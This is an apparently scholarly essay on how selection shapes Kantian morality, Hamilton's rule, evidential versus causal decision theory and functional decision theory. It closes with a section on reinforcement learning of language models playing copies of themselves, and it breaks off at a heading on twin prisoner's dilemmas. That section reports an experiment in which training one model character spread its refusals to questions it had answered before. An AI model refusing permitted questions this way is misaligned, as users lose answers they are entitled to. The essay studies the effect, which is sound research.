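People would sometimes rather meet a selfish person than homo moralis. Alger and Weibull describe an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which everyone in some country plays A and gets, say, 0.5 from each meeting. Someone who plays B against an A-player gets 1 and the A-player gets 2, but two people who both play B get nothing. A Kantian visitor (κ = 1) plays A 60% of the time, because that would be best if both players did it, and the locals she meets average 1.1. A selfish visitor always plays B, since 1 is more than 0.5, and the locals get 2. A visitor who cares equally about both payoffs does the same. The locals get less from the Kantian because she follows a rule meant for everyone when they aren't following it.

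### Siblings, schools and business partners

Alger and Weibull calculate σ for several ways of acquiring a preference:

- **Full siblings:** σ is 1/2. A child with a rare preference has one parent who carries it, and a sibling inherits from that parent half the time.
- **Half-siblings:** σ is 1/4, because there is only an even chance that the parent with the rare preference is the one they share.
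- **Siblings who may learn from others:** if each child copies a parent with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult, σ is ρ²/2. Both children have to copy a parent for the family to make them alike. At ρ = 0.8, σ is 0.32, and at ρ = 0.5 it is only 0.125.
- **Business partners:** if each school teaches its own business values, σ equals the share of graduates who go into business with a former schoolmate.

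The figures for siblings assume that parents choose each other without regard to type. If like marries like, σ is higher.

These values depend on the kind of interaction rather than on the person, so Alger and Weibull expect the same person to behave more morally towards a brother than towards a stranger in a large market. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a person's κ in one setting need not match her κ in another. A fair test would have to measure σ separately for each setting.

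### When players choose their partners

In all these examples σ comes from outside the model, but people who can leave a bad partner produce assortment themselves. In the August 2026 version of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Ziwei Wang and Jiabin Wu study stable arrangements, in which each pair plays an equilibrium, tossing a coin to assign roles if that helps, and no two people would both prefer to leave their current partners for each other. A preference is *dominant* if its carriers do at least as well as any rival type in every such arrangement, however common either type is.

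In one game, two people who take different roles get 8 and 2, while two who both try for the better role get 3 each. A player always gets more by trying for the better role, so two selfish people end up with 3 each. Two people who care about their combined payoff can flip a coin for the 8 and average 5 each. But a person who cares only about the combined payoff is equally content to take the 2 every time, which a partner can exploit. Neither selfishness nor pure concern for efficiency is therefore dominant in this game.

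Wang and Wu find two preferences that are dominant in every game if types are visible. A *morally constrained selfish* person values her own payoff when the pair's total is as high as possible, and values every other outcome at zero. A *parochial efficient* person values the pair's total when her partner is of her own type, and values every outcome with any other partner at zero.

When types are hidden, only the parochial preference is dominant in every game. Suppose the best roles yield 4 and 2, and some morally constrained people hold the role that yields 2. Two of them could pair up, toss a coin for the roles and average 3. But a person who proposes this may get an impostor who insists on the better role, and then the arrangement is worth only 1 to her. If fewer than half of those who look like her kind are genuine, she does better to stay in her current match. A parochial person in the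 same position values her current match at nothing, so even a small chance of finding her own type is worth taking.

This concern for efficiency differs from the morality of homo moralis, who imagines both players doing the same thing. At the narrow doorway, two people with κ = 1 each go ahead half the time and average 1, whereas a pair who toss a coin to decide who goes first average 2. Alger and Weibull note that moralists can coordinate if chance first assigns each player a role, since both can follow the rule "go ahead if you are player one".

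*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* also describes work from 2017 by Newton, who let assortativity itself evolve. In his model, Kantian preferences could prevail if their carriers also matched only with each other. In Wang and Wu's own model, the sorting comes from what people want instead of from a matching rule. But they count only the payoffs in settled arrangements, which leaves out whatever a mimic gains before her partners discover her type. The model is better at explaining why sorted groups of efficient people would last than how they would form.

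### How moral are people in the laboratory?

Games in which one person gives money to another can't separate morality from altruism, because the two motives imply the same trade-off between keeping and giving if both people were equally likely to be the giver. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, therefore used games in which one player moves after the other. At Tilburg University, 136 people made choices in 18 such games, a mix of prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. They chose for both roles, because chance would decide which one they played, and also stated what they expected others to do.

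These games can reveal a Kantian concern because someone who has it considers what she would do in the other role. She may trust a partner even if she expects him to keep all the money, because she would have shared it in his place. A selfish person with the same expectation would not trust him, nor would someone who cared only about her own earnings and about not falling behind.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ for each person, together with attitudes to having more or less than the other player. After they excluded 27 people whose choices gave implausibly large estimates, the median κ among the remaining 109 was 0.18 and the mean was 0.24. Treating everyone as a single average person gave 0.21. The evidence for some Kantian concern is better than the evidence for any particular amount, because this last estimate falls to 0.10 if one assumes that people don't mind risk, and rises to 0.36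 if one replaces their stated expectations with what others actually did.

On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, pure self-interest best described 37 of the 109 people, pure homo moralis 23, and κ combined with an attitude to inequality another 11. In a later version of the paper, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) sort people into two or three types, each combining a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both.

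A κ of about 0.2 would not by itself make anyone cooperate in the standing game, where cooperation requires a κ above 1/4. For the theorem to explain this value, σ would also have to be about 0.2, as it would be for siblings who each copied a parent 63% of the time. But nobody has measured σ for the interactions in which these students acquired their values, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. The variation between people also fits poorly with a theory that predicts one κ for everyone, although some of it must be noise because each person played only 18 games. Alger lists whether several preferences can stably coexist as an open question.

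### Money, larger groups and rival explanations

Experimenters pay people in money, but the theorem concerns fitness. Alger reports that in 2020 she, Weibull and Laurent Lehmann studied this difference, using a population divided into groups with limited migration. Homo moralis remained stable when its formula applied to fitness. When people's preferences were about material payoffs, the stable preference combined self-interest and Kantian concern with either altruism or spite towards the other player. The theory is therefore consistent with a person having a Kantian concern and being spiteful about money.

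*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) makes a related criticism. If π stands for money, homo moralis still cares only about monetary outcomes, real or hypothetical, and so cannot explain some regular experimental findings. Homo moralis would make the same choice however an experimenter worded the options, as long as the sums stayed the same.

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups. A consumer imagines that each other consumer independently switches to her strategy with probability κ. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 to the buyer and does harm worth 0.01 to each of 200 other people, all of whom face the same choice. She ignores the harm she does to them, but imagines that buying would lead to 200κ more purchases by others, which would do her 2κ of harm. She buys only if κ is below 1/2. The same degree of morality, κ, therefore has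 more effect in a large group than in a small one.

The same behaviour can also come from different motives. In a *Berge equilibrium*, each player does what is best for the others, as the Golden Rule recommends. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) argues that in symmetric social dilemmas, sufficiently assortative pairing selects the same cooperation without anyone consciously following that rule. *Kantian Morality in Non Human Primates* looks for κ in the choices of other primates, but treats it only as a number that helps predict behaviour, not as evidence of conscious moral reasoning.

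*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out that a Kantian concern has much the same mathematical effect as a false belief that one's own choice influences the other player's. It argues for the moral interpretation because that doesn't require people to be mistaken. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked people what they expected others to do, but not whether those expectations depended on their own choice. Someone who thinks "if I share, he probably will too" could therefore look like a moralist in their data. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to ask people what they expect their partner to do for each choice they might make themselves.

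## Does selection favour evidential reasoning, or only behaviour that resembles it?

Someone who thinks "if I share, he probably will too" is reasoning evidentially, and there is a simple argument that selection should favour such people. When pairing is correlated, selection favours types according to the same kind of conditional expectation that evidential decision theory (EDT) uses to rank acts. For example, in a half-and-half population with an index of assortativity (σ) of 0.8, cooperators in the standing prisoner's dilemma earn an average payoff of 0.81 and defectors 0.64. An evidential reasoner using these figures cooperates, while a selfish follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects. If evidential reasoners meet their own kind as often as the cooperators do, they should spread.

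The argument moves from an expectation given a *type*, which is how fitness is defined, to an expectation given an *act*, which is what EDT uses. The two are equal here only because each type always performs the same act.

### One formula, as a belief or as a value

Suppose an evidential reasoner believes that her partner will copy her act with probability σ and will otherwise play y whatever she does. Her expected payoff from x is

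(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x)

A homo moralis with degree of morality σ maximises exactly this, so the theorem that selection favours homo moralis may look like a theorem about evidential reasoners. Max's 90% confidence that Moritz would choose as he did also fits the formula, since Moritz would match Max's choice 90% of the time if he copied it 80% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin.

However, the moralist and the evidential reasoner have different beliefs. The moral consumer in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* evaluates a hypothetical situation in which others act like her, but the paper stresses that she does not falsely believe they will. If she had to bet on her partner's choice, she would accept the same odds whether she was about to cooperate or defect, whereas an evidential reasoner would want different odds in each case.

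A homo moralis and an evidential reasoner also act differently when they choose at random. At the narrow doorway, if only one person goes ahead, that person gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. A homo moralis with κ = 1/2 imagines her partner adopting her *probability* of going ahead, with each of them randomising independently. Among others like herself, she goes ahead 58% of the time. An evidential reasoner who thinks her partner copies her *act* half the time expects nothing when her partner copies her, whichever act she picks. Only the other cases affect her choice, so she goes ahead 75% of the time, as a selfish causal reasoner would.

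Inheritance works like the moralist's reasoning here, because siblings with a gene for going ahead 58% of the time share that probability but randomise independently. They get an average payoff of 0.97 when they meet, compared with 0.75 for two people who go ahead 75% of the time. An evidential reasoner can do as well only if she treats choosing a probability as her act and thinks her partner might copy that choice.

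### Different reasoners who make the same choice

Two siblings can each give up 1 to provide the other with 3. Since σ is 1/2, selection favours helping. The table lists four people who decide in different ways and shows how much better helping looks to each of them than not helping.

| | Advantage of helping |
|---|---|
| **Selfish causal reasoner** | −1 |
| **Selfish evidential reasoner who expects to be copied half the time** | 0.5 |
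| **Causal reasoner who gives the sibling's payoff a weight of 1/2** | 0.5 |
| **Causal reasoner with a degree of morality of 1/2** | 0.5 |

The last three help in exactly the same circumstances, so selection cannot favour one over another in this game. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, prove that the altruistic and the moral preference lead to the same equilibria whenever help has a fixed cost and a fixed benefit. They conclude that even where animals behave as if maximising their own payoff plus a share of their relatives', other goals also fit their behaviour.

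In other games, the altruist can make the wrong choice. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms 2002) describes clones who play only with copies of themselves. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get 7 and the cooperator would get 1. Cooperators must outcompete defectors, because mixed pairs never form. But someone who cared as much about her clone's payoff as her own would defect against a cooperator, since the total would be 8 instead of 6. A complete moralist compares 3 with 2 and cooperates, and so does an evidential reasoner who is certain that her clone will make the same choice she does.

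Even so, the success of the evidential formula is not evidence that animals reason evidentially, because a creature with the right preferences has no need to. Combining those preferences with evidential reasoning could be harmful. Suppose a sister cares half as much about her brother as about herself, and also believes that he will copy her half the time. She can give up 1 to provide him with 1.5. She expects to lose 0.25 herself, because his possible help is worth only 0.75 to her. She expects him to gain 1, which is the 1.5 he receives minus the 0.5 he gives up on average in return. She counts half of his gain, which outweighs her loss, so she helps. Selection works against this choice because helpers lose 0.25 on average. She has counted their relatedness twice, once as affection and once as evidence. If people already love their relatives about as much as Hamilton's rule requires, selection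 should work against their also treating their own choices as evidence of what those relatives will do.

Someone's choice in Newcomb's problem does not show which decision theory they use either. Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that causal decision theorists should take one box, once their model of the decision includes how their own beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions. Most causal theorists disagree, but someone who takes one box may be using Spohn's version of causal decision theory rather than EDT.

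### A gene that stops people smoking

The best-known objection to EDT concerns smoking. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer. The philosopher Stern calls this case "Big Tobacco's Dream", because tobacco companies once hoped it was true. Smokers would still get cancer more often than other people, so a simple evidential reasoner would avoid smoking, even though this would not improve her health. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that she would also have to give up coffee if a gene made people both fond of coffee and prone to cancer.

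Selection does not favour avoiding smoking merely because smokers have lower fitness. Suppose that a fifth of the population carry the cancer gene. They all smoke, nobody else does, and the cancer lowers their fitness from 1 to 0.7. Smoking helps them make friends, which raises it to 0.75. Now a second gene appears, inherited independently of the first, that makes people dislike cigarettes. Its carriers are as likely as anyone to have the cancer gene. Those who have both genes don't smoke, so their fitness is 0.7 instead of 0.75, and the rest have a fitness of 1. Average fitness is 0.94 with the new gene and 0.95 without it, so the new gene dies out, even though non-smokers have much higher fitness than smokers. If smoking had no effect on fitness, neither would the new gene.

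Fitness is still a conditional expectation in this example. Conditioning on having the new gene gives the right answer, but conditioning on not smoking gives the wrong one, because most non-smokers lack the cancer gene and the new gene cannot remove it from someone who has it.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that pairing is random and that everyone cooperates on sunny days and defects on cloudy ones, which are equally common. People get 0.9 when they cooperate and 0.6 when they defect, an average of 0.75. Partners' acts are perfectly correlated, yet a mutant who always defects gets 1 on sunny days and 0.6 on cloudy ones. She averages 0.8, so her type spreads. Other people cooperate because of the weather, which her defection does not affect.

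Selection favours a gene for its effects. These include its carriers' own acts and the way other people respond to them. When relatives meet, they also include the acts of other carriers, because the same gene is at work in both partners. Selection therefore takes account of the correlation between siblings but not the correlation due to sunshine. As a partial exception, a gene with no effects can spread for a time if it lies next to a useful one on the same chromosome, because children usually inherit both. The association weakens over the generations as the two genes become separated.

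Defenders of EDT reply to the smoking case that someone with the gene would presumably feel a craving, and once she had noticed it, lighting a cigarette would give her no further evidence about her health. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains how Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended this idea to other cases. On their view, whatever causes a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows exactly what those are, her choice gives her no further evidence about its causes, and EDT agrees with CDT. Skyrms showed that deliberation need not lead to this result, because a reasoner may get stuck before the correlation disappears. Huttegger offers other models of deliberation in which it does disappear, unless the reasoner doubts that she will be able to carry out her decision.

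This reply is a problem for the view that selection favours EDT. If a person can learn from self-knowledge that smoking is safe, she should also be able to learn that her partner's choice does not depend on hers, and then she defects. When σ is 0.8, members of a population of such people get 0.6 each, and cooperators with less self-knowledge can invade. So the evidential reasoners who cooperate are those who know themselves less well, and in the smoking case they would give up cigarettes without benefiting from it.

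### Whose correlation is it?

An evidential reasoner acts on her own estimate of the correlation, but σ measures who meets whom. Suppose σ is 0.8 and everyone is an evidential reasoner who believes that her partner will copy her with that probability. They all cooperate. When one of them occasionally defects by accident, her partner still cooperates, and she gets a payoff of 1.

Anyone who learned from these accidents would conclude that defectors meet with cooperation as often as cooperators do. She would then stop treating her own choice as evidence of her partner's, and she would defect. If everybody drew this conclusion, fitness would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. People who kept the old belief whatever they saw could then invade, because they would meet their own kind 80% of the time and average 0.72.

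An evidential reasoner can object that an accident is not a decision, and that she needs to know how partners behave when people like her defect on purpose. That is the right question, but she cannot answer it from experience in a population where nobody defects on purpose. The index σ measures how often rare mutants meet each other, which the residents cannot observe. To behave as selection favours, residents would have to keep believing that their partners copy them, even though their experience seems to contradict this. Moralists behave the same way without needing to believe anything false about their partners.

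### Is inclusive fitness the causal quantity?

Biologists have a similar dispute about Hamilton's rule. Take the siblings again, where helping costs 1 and provides 3. There are two ways to calculate the advantage of being a helper:

- **Direct fitness** counts the offspring an individual has herself, including those she owes to other people's help. A helper loses 1, but her partner is 50 percentage points likelier to be a helper too, which is worth 1.5 to her.
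- **Inclusive fitness** counts what an individual causes. A helper takes 1 from herself and gives 3 to a sibling, and the 3 has a weight of 1/2 because of their relatedness.

Both methods give 0.5, but the 1.5 means something different in each. In the direct-fitness calculation, it is help she receives but does not cause by helping, like the money in Newcomb's opaque box. In the inclusive-fitness calculation, it is an effect of her helping. Someone who maximised direct fitness would therefore have to reason evidentially, while someone who maximised inclusive fitness could reason causally and care about relatives.

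In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens (2019) argues that biologists are wrong to treat the direct and inclusive fitness methods as interchangeable descriptions of one causal process. According to Martens, the direct method is ambiguous about what causes what, and only the inclusive fitness method separates the causes properly. Martens supports this with a parallel between the structures of inclusive fitness theory and causal decision theory. If that is right, the natural way to think of an animal that helps its sister is as a causal reasoner with unselfish aims.

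Skyrms puts less weight on the difference. He compares the average that uses conditional probabilities, as in Jeffrey's decision theory, with the one that uses unconditional probabilities, as in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory. Hamilton's correction for relatedness is the first minus the second. In the half-and-half population with σ = 0.8, cooperators have a Savage average of 0.45 and a correction of 0.36, which add up to 0.81. Defectors have 0.8 and a correction of −0.16, which gives 0.64. Inclusive fitness is thus ordinary expected fitness calculated another way. Skyrms adds that the real players in evolutionary game theory are strategies, which persist while individuals are replaced. On this view, it hardly matters whether one cooperator's act influences another's, since both acts belong to the same player.

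The two methods also agree less generally than this suggests. Birch (2016), in *Hamilton's two conceptions of social fitness*, shows that Hamilton's argument for their equivalence assumes that an individual's fitness is a sum of separate contributions from different actors, and that the actor alone controls the size of each contribution. If the first assumption fails, neither measure works in its original form. If only the second fails, direct fitness may still work but inclusive fitness does not. The standing game doesn't meet these conditions, for the same reason it doesn't fit the simple form of Hamilton's rule. Birch still thinks inclusive fitness offers a valuable perspective. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, adds that the assumptions are approximately true under a kind of weak selection, which Hamilton thought built complex adaptations.

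To find out what cooperation causes, Okasha and Martens imagine an experiment in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*. They turn a random defector into a cooperator and leave his partner unchanged. In the half-and-half population, nine defectors in ten have a partner who defects, so the switch lowers his payoff by 0.55 on average. Turning a random cooperator into a defector raises her payoff by 0.15 on average. Either way, the individual does better by defecting. Yet cooperators average 0.17 more than defectors, because they are more often paired with other cooperators.

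The experiment also shows a problem for causal readings of Hamilton's rule. Biologists can make the rule fit any game by estimating cost and benefit statistically, but here that method puts the cost of cooperating at 0.35, which matches neither experiment. Okasha and Martens found that one can obtain the statistical figure by choosing which defectors to switch so that a certain measure of assortment stays constant, but they concede that there is no independent reason to prefer that measure. Birch discusses a trait that raises a similar problem, which makes its carriers seek out fit individuals. The carriers have no effect on anyone's fitness, and selection does not make them more common, but anyone who looked only at the statistics would think that they were helping their companions.

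Van Veelen (2025) argues in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that there is a family of such rules, from simple ones for traits with no social effects to more complicated ones for games like this. If so, cost and benefit have a clear meaning only once we know how the behaviour affects fitness.

### Predictors who can see a person's type

So far the correlation has come from meeting one's own kind. Visible types provide another kind, and Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, used it to turn Newcomb's problem into an evolutionary game. Their model has a population of predictors and a population of people whose choices they predict, and it pairs members of the two at random. A predictor can see which of two types the other person is:

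- *Backtrackers* take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected payoffs. They reason that if they took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so they take one.
- The others treat their choice as disconnected from the prediction, so they take both.

Suppose that money counts as fitness and predictors make no mistakes. Backtrackers then get £1,000,000 and the others £1,000, so backtracking spreads. Albert and Heiner show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causes. A person's type causes both the prediction and, later, the choice, so the choice doesn't have to affect the earlier prediction.

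A causal theorist can accept all of this, since it is better to be born a backtracker. But she would point to a third type, who looks exactly like a backtracker to the predictor and then takes both boxes. This type gets £1,001,000 and would replace the backtrackers. Whether backtracking lasts therefore depends on whether a mutation can change the choice without changing what predictors see.

This threat shows why it matters which correlation an evidential reasoner relies on. Her decision may be correlated with her partner's *decision*, because they think alike, or with his *belief* about her decision, because he understands her well and cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate. EDT adds the two together. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, she helps when the two correlations together raise the probability of her partner's help by more than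 1/3.

Selection affects the two correlations differently. A mimic can defect and still benefit from her partner's belief that she will cooperate, as long as he doesn't notice. But a mutant who defects loses the benefit of meeting cooperative copies of herself, because her copies have the same mutation and defect too. For the causal theorist, too, the correlations differ, because she has reason to acquire a visibly trustworthy character that other people will respond to, but no such reason to become more like a stranger who happens to think as she does, since that would not change the stranger.

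### "Why aren't you rich?"

If selection favours one-boxing, one-boxers can cite their wealth with more confidence. Causal theorists still reply that the predictor gave one-boxers better options, in effect rewarding irrationality. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue, describes a case that makes causal theorists look worse, in which one of them sticks his finger into an electrical outlet to reduce the shocks he gets. The outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts that a person will touch it, it shocks him when he does, or gives him a slightly stronger shock from a distance if he doesn't. People who touch these outlets do worse than people who leave them alone, and the causal theorist expects this to continue. He touches the outlet anyway because, once it has predicted that he will, not touching it would hurt more.

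The same reply works against the evolutionary argument. Selection depends on how whole types fare, each in the situations it tends to face, while a person making a choice compares the acts available in one situation. A different predictor might fill the box only for people who reason causally, and selection would then favour CDT. One-boxers can fairly answer that Newcomb's predictor isn't biased in this way, since it responds only to what people will choose and would reward someone who took just the opaque box because it came first alphabetically. That defends the game against the charge of rewarding irrationality, but it doesn't give a person facing a full box a reason to leave £1,000 behind.

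### Policies that nobody would choose on the spot

In these examples, selection favours taking one box when types are visible and favours smoking when a gene causes the cancer. Simple EDT gives only the first of these answers, and CDT gives only the second. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* proposes a theory designed to give both, and to recommend cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners. Under its successor, *functional decision theory* (FDT), people should choose as if they were determining the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in a copy of themselves or in a predictor's model of them.

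Topper tested FDT in an evolutionary simulation in which ten thousand players met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7, and mutual defection paid each 4. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Each player saw a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. One type always defected, as CDT recommends, another always cooperated, and FDT players cooperated only with those who looked like FDT players. When the types were equally common, FDT players averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT players then took over the population. When signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT players always defected and had no advantage.

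The simulation shows that players do better when they recognise and cooperate with their own kind, as earlier models had found. It does not show that they need FDT to do so, because an evidential reasoner would cooperate on the same signals, as would a causal reasoner who liked cooperating with her own type. It also leaves out mimics. In a population of only FDT players, each averages 6.7, but a defector who gave off the same signals would average 9.4. When defectors started as about 90% of the population, FDT spread only with a steady supply of random mutations. Until the two types were about equally common, FDT players saw no point in cooperating and did no better than defectors.

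Topper's second game, Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, separates FDT from EDT as well. The predictor fills the large box only for someone who would leave the small one alone after seeing both full. An evidential reasoner who sees both full takes both, because her choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people who would take both average 1,100, and people who would take only the large one average 9,910. Selection therefore favours taking only the large box, which both EDT and CDT reject.

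The revengeful responders in the ultimatum game are in a similar position. An evidential reasoner who cares only about money accepts an unfair offer, just as a causal reasoner would, but selection favours responders who refuse such offers if proposers can recognise them. Examples like this have led some people to claim that evolution favours *updateless* policies. An updateless person does what she would have committed to doing before she knew what situation she would face. In the evolutionary version, the commitment dates from the mutation that produced her type.

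The claim describes people's behaviour in these two games well, but it doesn't explain much about how they reason. People who turn down insulting offers are usually angry and aren't thinking about what they would have agreed to in advance, and a causal reasoner with a taste for revenge behaves the same way. The claim also holds only if someone can predict what a person will do, because a hidden taste for revenge dies out in a large population.

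Selection and FDT also differ in which individuals count as copies. Under FDT, two unrelated people who reason in exactly the same way are copies of each other, so each has a reason to cooperate. But if a mutation made one of them defect, the other's reasoning would not change. Unless he noticed the difference, he would keep cooperating, and the mutant would get 1 instead of 0.9.

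## What reinforcement learning selects when a model plays against its own copies

Exact copies are common among language models, the systems behind chatbots, whereas two people rarely reason in exactly the same way. A developer can run one model many times at once and have the copies interact. Whether they learn to cooperate depends on how they are scored during training.

A language model chooses each piece of text at random according to a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. Together, these probabilities are its *policy*, and they depend on adjustable values called weights. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

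### Types, fitness and pairing in training

Some simple forms of reinforcement learning follow the replicator equation exactly. Suppose a learner chooses among actions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each choice, it raises the probability of the action it has just taken, closing a fraction of the gap to 1 equal to the payoff, and lowers the other probabilities in proportion. The average change in the probability of action i is then

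pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the average payoff of that action and ū is the average over all actions. This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. The other terms of evolutionary theory also have counterparts in training:

| In evolution | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| **Type** | A kind of answer, or the reasoning that leads to it |
| **Share of the population** | Probability that the model gives that kind of answer |
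| **Fitness** | Score |
| **Pairing** | The choice of opponents against which an answer is scored |

Many developers train language models with a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the training reinforces each answer according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does when there are only good and bad answers. If p is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

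dp/dt = −η[p(1 − p)]²(f_good − f_bad)

where η sets the speed of learning and each f is the average score of that kind of answer relative to the group. The replicator equation has p(1 − p) without the square. The extra factor is 1/4 when both kinds are equally common but only about 1/100 when one of them makes up 1% of answers, so rare answers spread more slowly than rare types do in the replicator equation.

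The analogy with evolution fails in other ways too. Under the replicator equation, two types with the same fitness keep the same proportions. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, when several kinds of answer are equally good, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the rest. The method also has no real equivalent of mutation, because it cannot reinforce an answer that the model never gives. And an answer's fitness depends on its score, which need not reflect its quality. If the scorer approves bad answers more often than good ones, the bad answers take over, as they did when Rad and colleagues used deliberately corrupted scores to train a small model to write Python programs.

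The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so reinforcing one answer can change many others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model that answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when the label "Distribution: A" came before the question, and refused when the label was B. Bob did the reverse. The researchers then trained the model on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers, until it always answered as Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although only the labels differed. Alice's refusals spread along with her correct answers, much as a useless gene can spread by lying next to a useful one. The researchers put both characters into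 the model on purpose, so the experiment shows that such side effects can happen, but not how common they are.

### One game under two comparisons

Suppose a model plays the following game once against a copy of itself. Each entry is the row player's score.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the copy's by 2, whatever the copy does, so the game is a donation game. By Hamilton's rule, cooperators spread if the index of assortativity, σ, is above 1/2. The index is 1 if the training compares whole policies, but not if it compares answers from a single policy, even though the players have the same weights in both cases.

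To compare whole policies, a developer could make many versions of the model with slightly different weights and have each version play an independent copy of itself. If a version cooperates with probability q, so does its copy, and its average score is

q² × 1 + q(1 − q) × (−1) + (1 − q)q × 2 + (1 − q)² × 0 = q

A version that cooperates 60% of the time scores an average of 0.6, and one that cooperates half the time scores an average of 0.5. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring versions and varies them again, selection favors cooperation.

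Now suppose the developer samples n answers from one version, scores each against all the others, and reinforces it relative to the group's average. If k of the answers cooperate, the average scores are

- for a defector, 2k/(n − 1)
- for a cooperator, [(k − 1) − (n − k)]/(n − 1) = (2k − n − 1)/(n − 1)

Each defector scores (n + 1)/(n − 1) more than each cooperator, however many cooperators there are. In a group of 16 with 12 cooperators, for example, each defector gets 1.6, each cooperator gets about 0.47, and the group averages 0.75. Training therefore makes defection more likely until the model almost always defects and its answers score about 0.

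In this second comparison, σ is slightly negative, at −1/(n − 1), because no answer plays against itself. Among its n − 1 opponents, a cooperator has k − 1 cooperators and a defector has k. Like the sunny weather that made everyone cooperate in the earlier example, the shared weights don't raise σ, because they give cooperating and defecting answers the same pool of opponents.

If a player cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q, the player's average score is 2q − p. A change in the weights that raises both probabilities by one percentage point raises the score by 0.01. But answers sampled from the same weights all face the same q, so comparing them shows only that cooperating lowers the player's own score by 1. Causal decision theory also holds the copy's behavior fixed when it evaluates an act.

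Defection wins even without subtracting the group's average. If 90% of a very large group cooperates, cooperators average 0.8 and defectors 1.8. Training on these raw scores would reinforce both actions, but defection more strongly. Since their probabilities must add up to 1, cooperation would become less likely.

Scoring each answer by the *pair's* total would reverse the result. A cooperating answer would then average 1 + q and a defecting one q, so cooperation would win even though all the answers came from the same weights. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to please an overseer who rewards them according to the expected value of what they did, and finds that their behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as their own. For example, an overseer who took one copy's cooperation as evidence that the other had also cooperated, and rewarded it accordingly, would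 encourage cooperation.

### Policies on which a learner can settle

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. These agents estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. The paper proves that if such an agent keeps trying every action, learns accurate values and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, much as Jeffrey used the word, meaning that no other action would do better given that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the game above, the only such policy is to defect every time.

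In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But an agent that nearly always takes one box gets about 15 on the rare occasions when it takes both, because the predictor responds to its policy rather than to each choice. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes, and its average reward falls to 5.

Learners of this kind also miss the advantages of a visible disposition. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks worthwhile. Once careful cars are common and people know how they behave, other drivers cut in front of them. Comparing days won't detect this disadvantage, because it comes from the car's reputation. The same is true of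 benefits. In the ultimatum game, visibly vengeful responders get better offers, but a responder that compared accepting with rejecting, one offer at a time, would learn to accept everything.

Not every learner ends up at a ratifiable policy. If the only ratifiable policy is to toss a coin, an agent that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best may never settle. An agent that stops experimenting can keep taking one box forever, because it never finds out what it would get by taking both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar possibility for two copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. A player who believes that its copy will do as it does can therefore keep cooperating, at least until an accidental defection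 contradicts that belief.

The theorem covers agents that learn the value of each action, whereas GRPO adjusts the probabilities of answers directly. Both kinds of learning lead to defection in the game against a copy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats the theorem as a reason to develop methods that evaluate policies more directly.

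### Kimi K2.6 in twin prisoner's dilemmas

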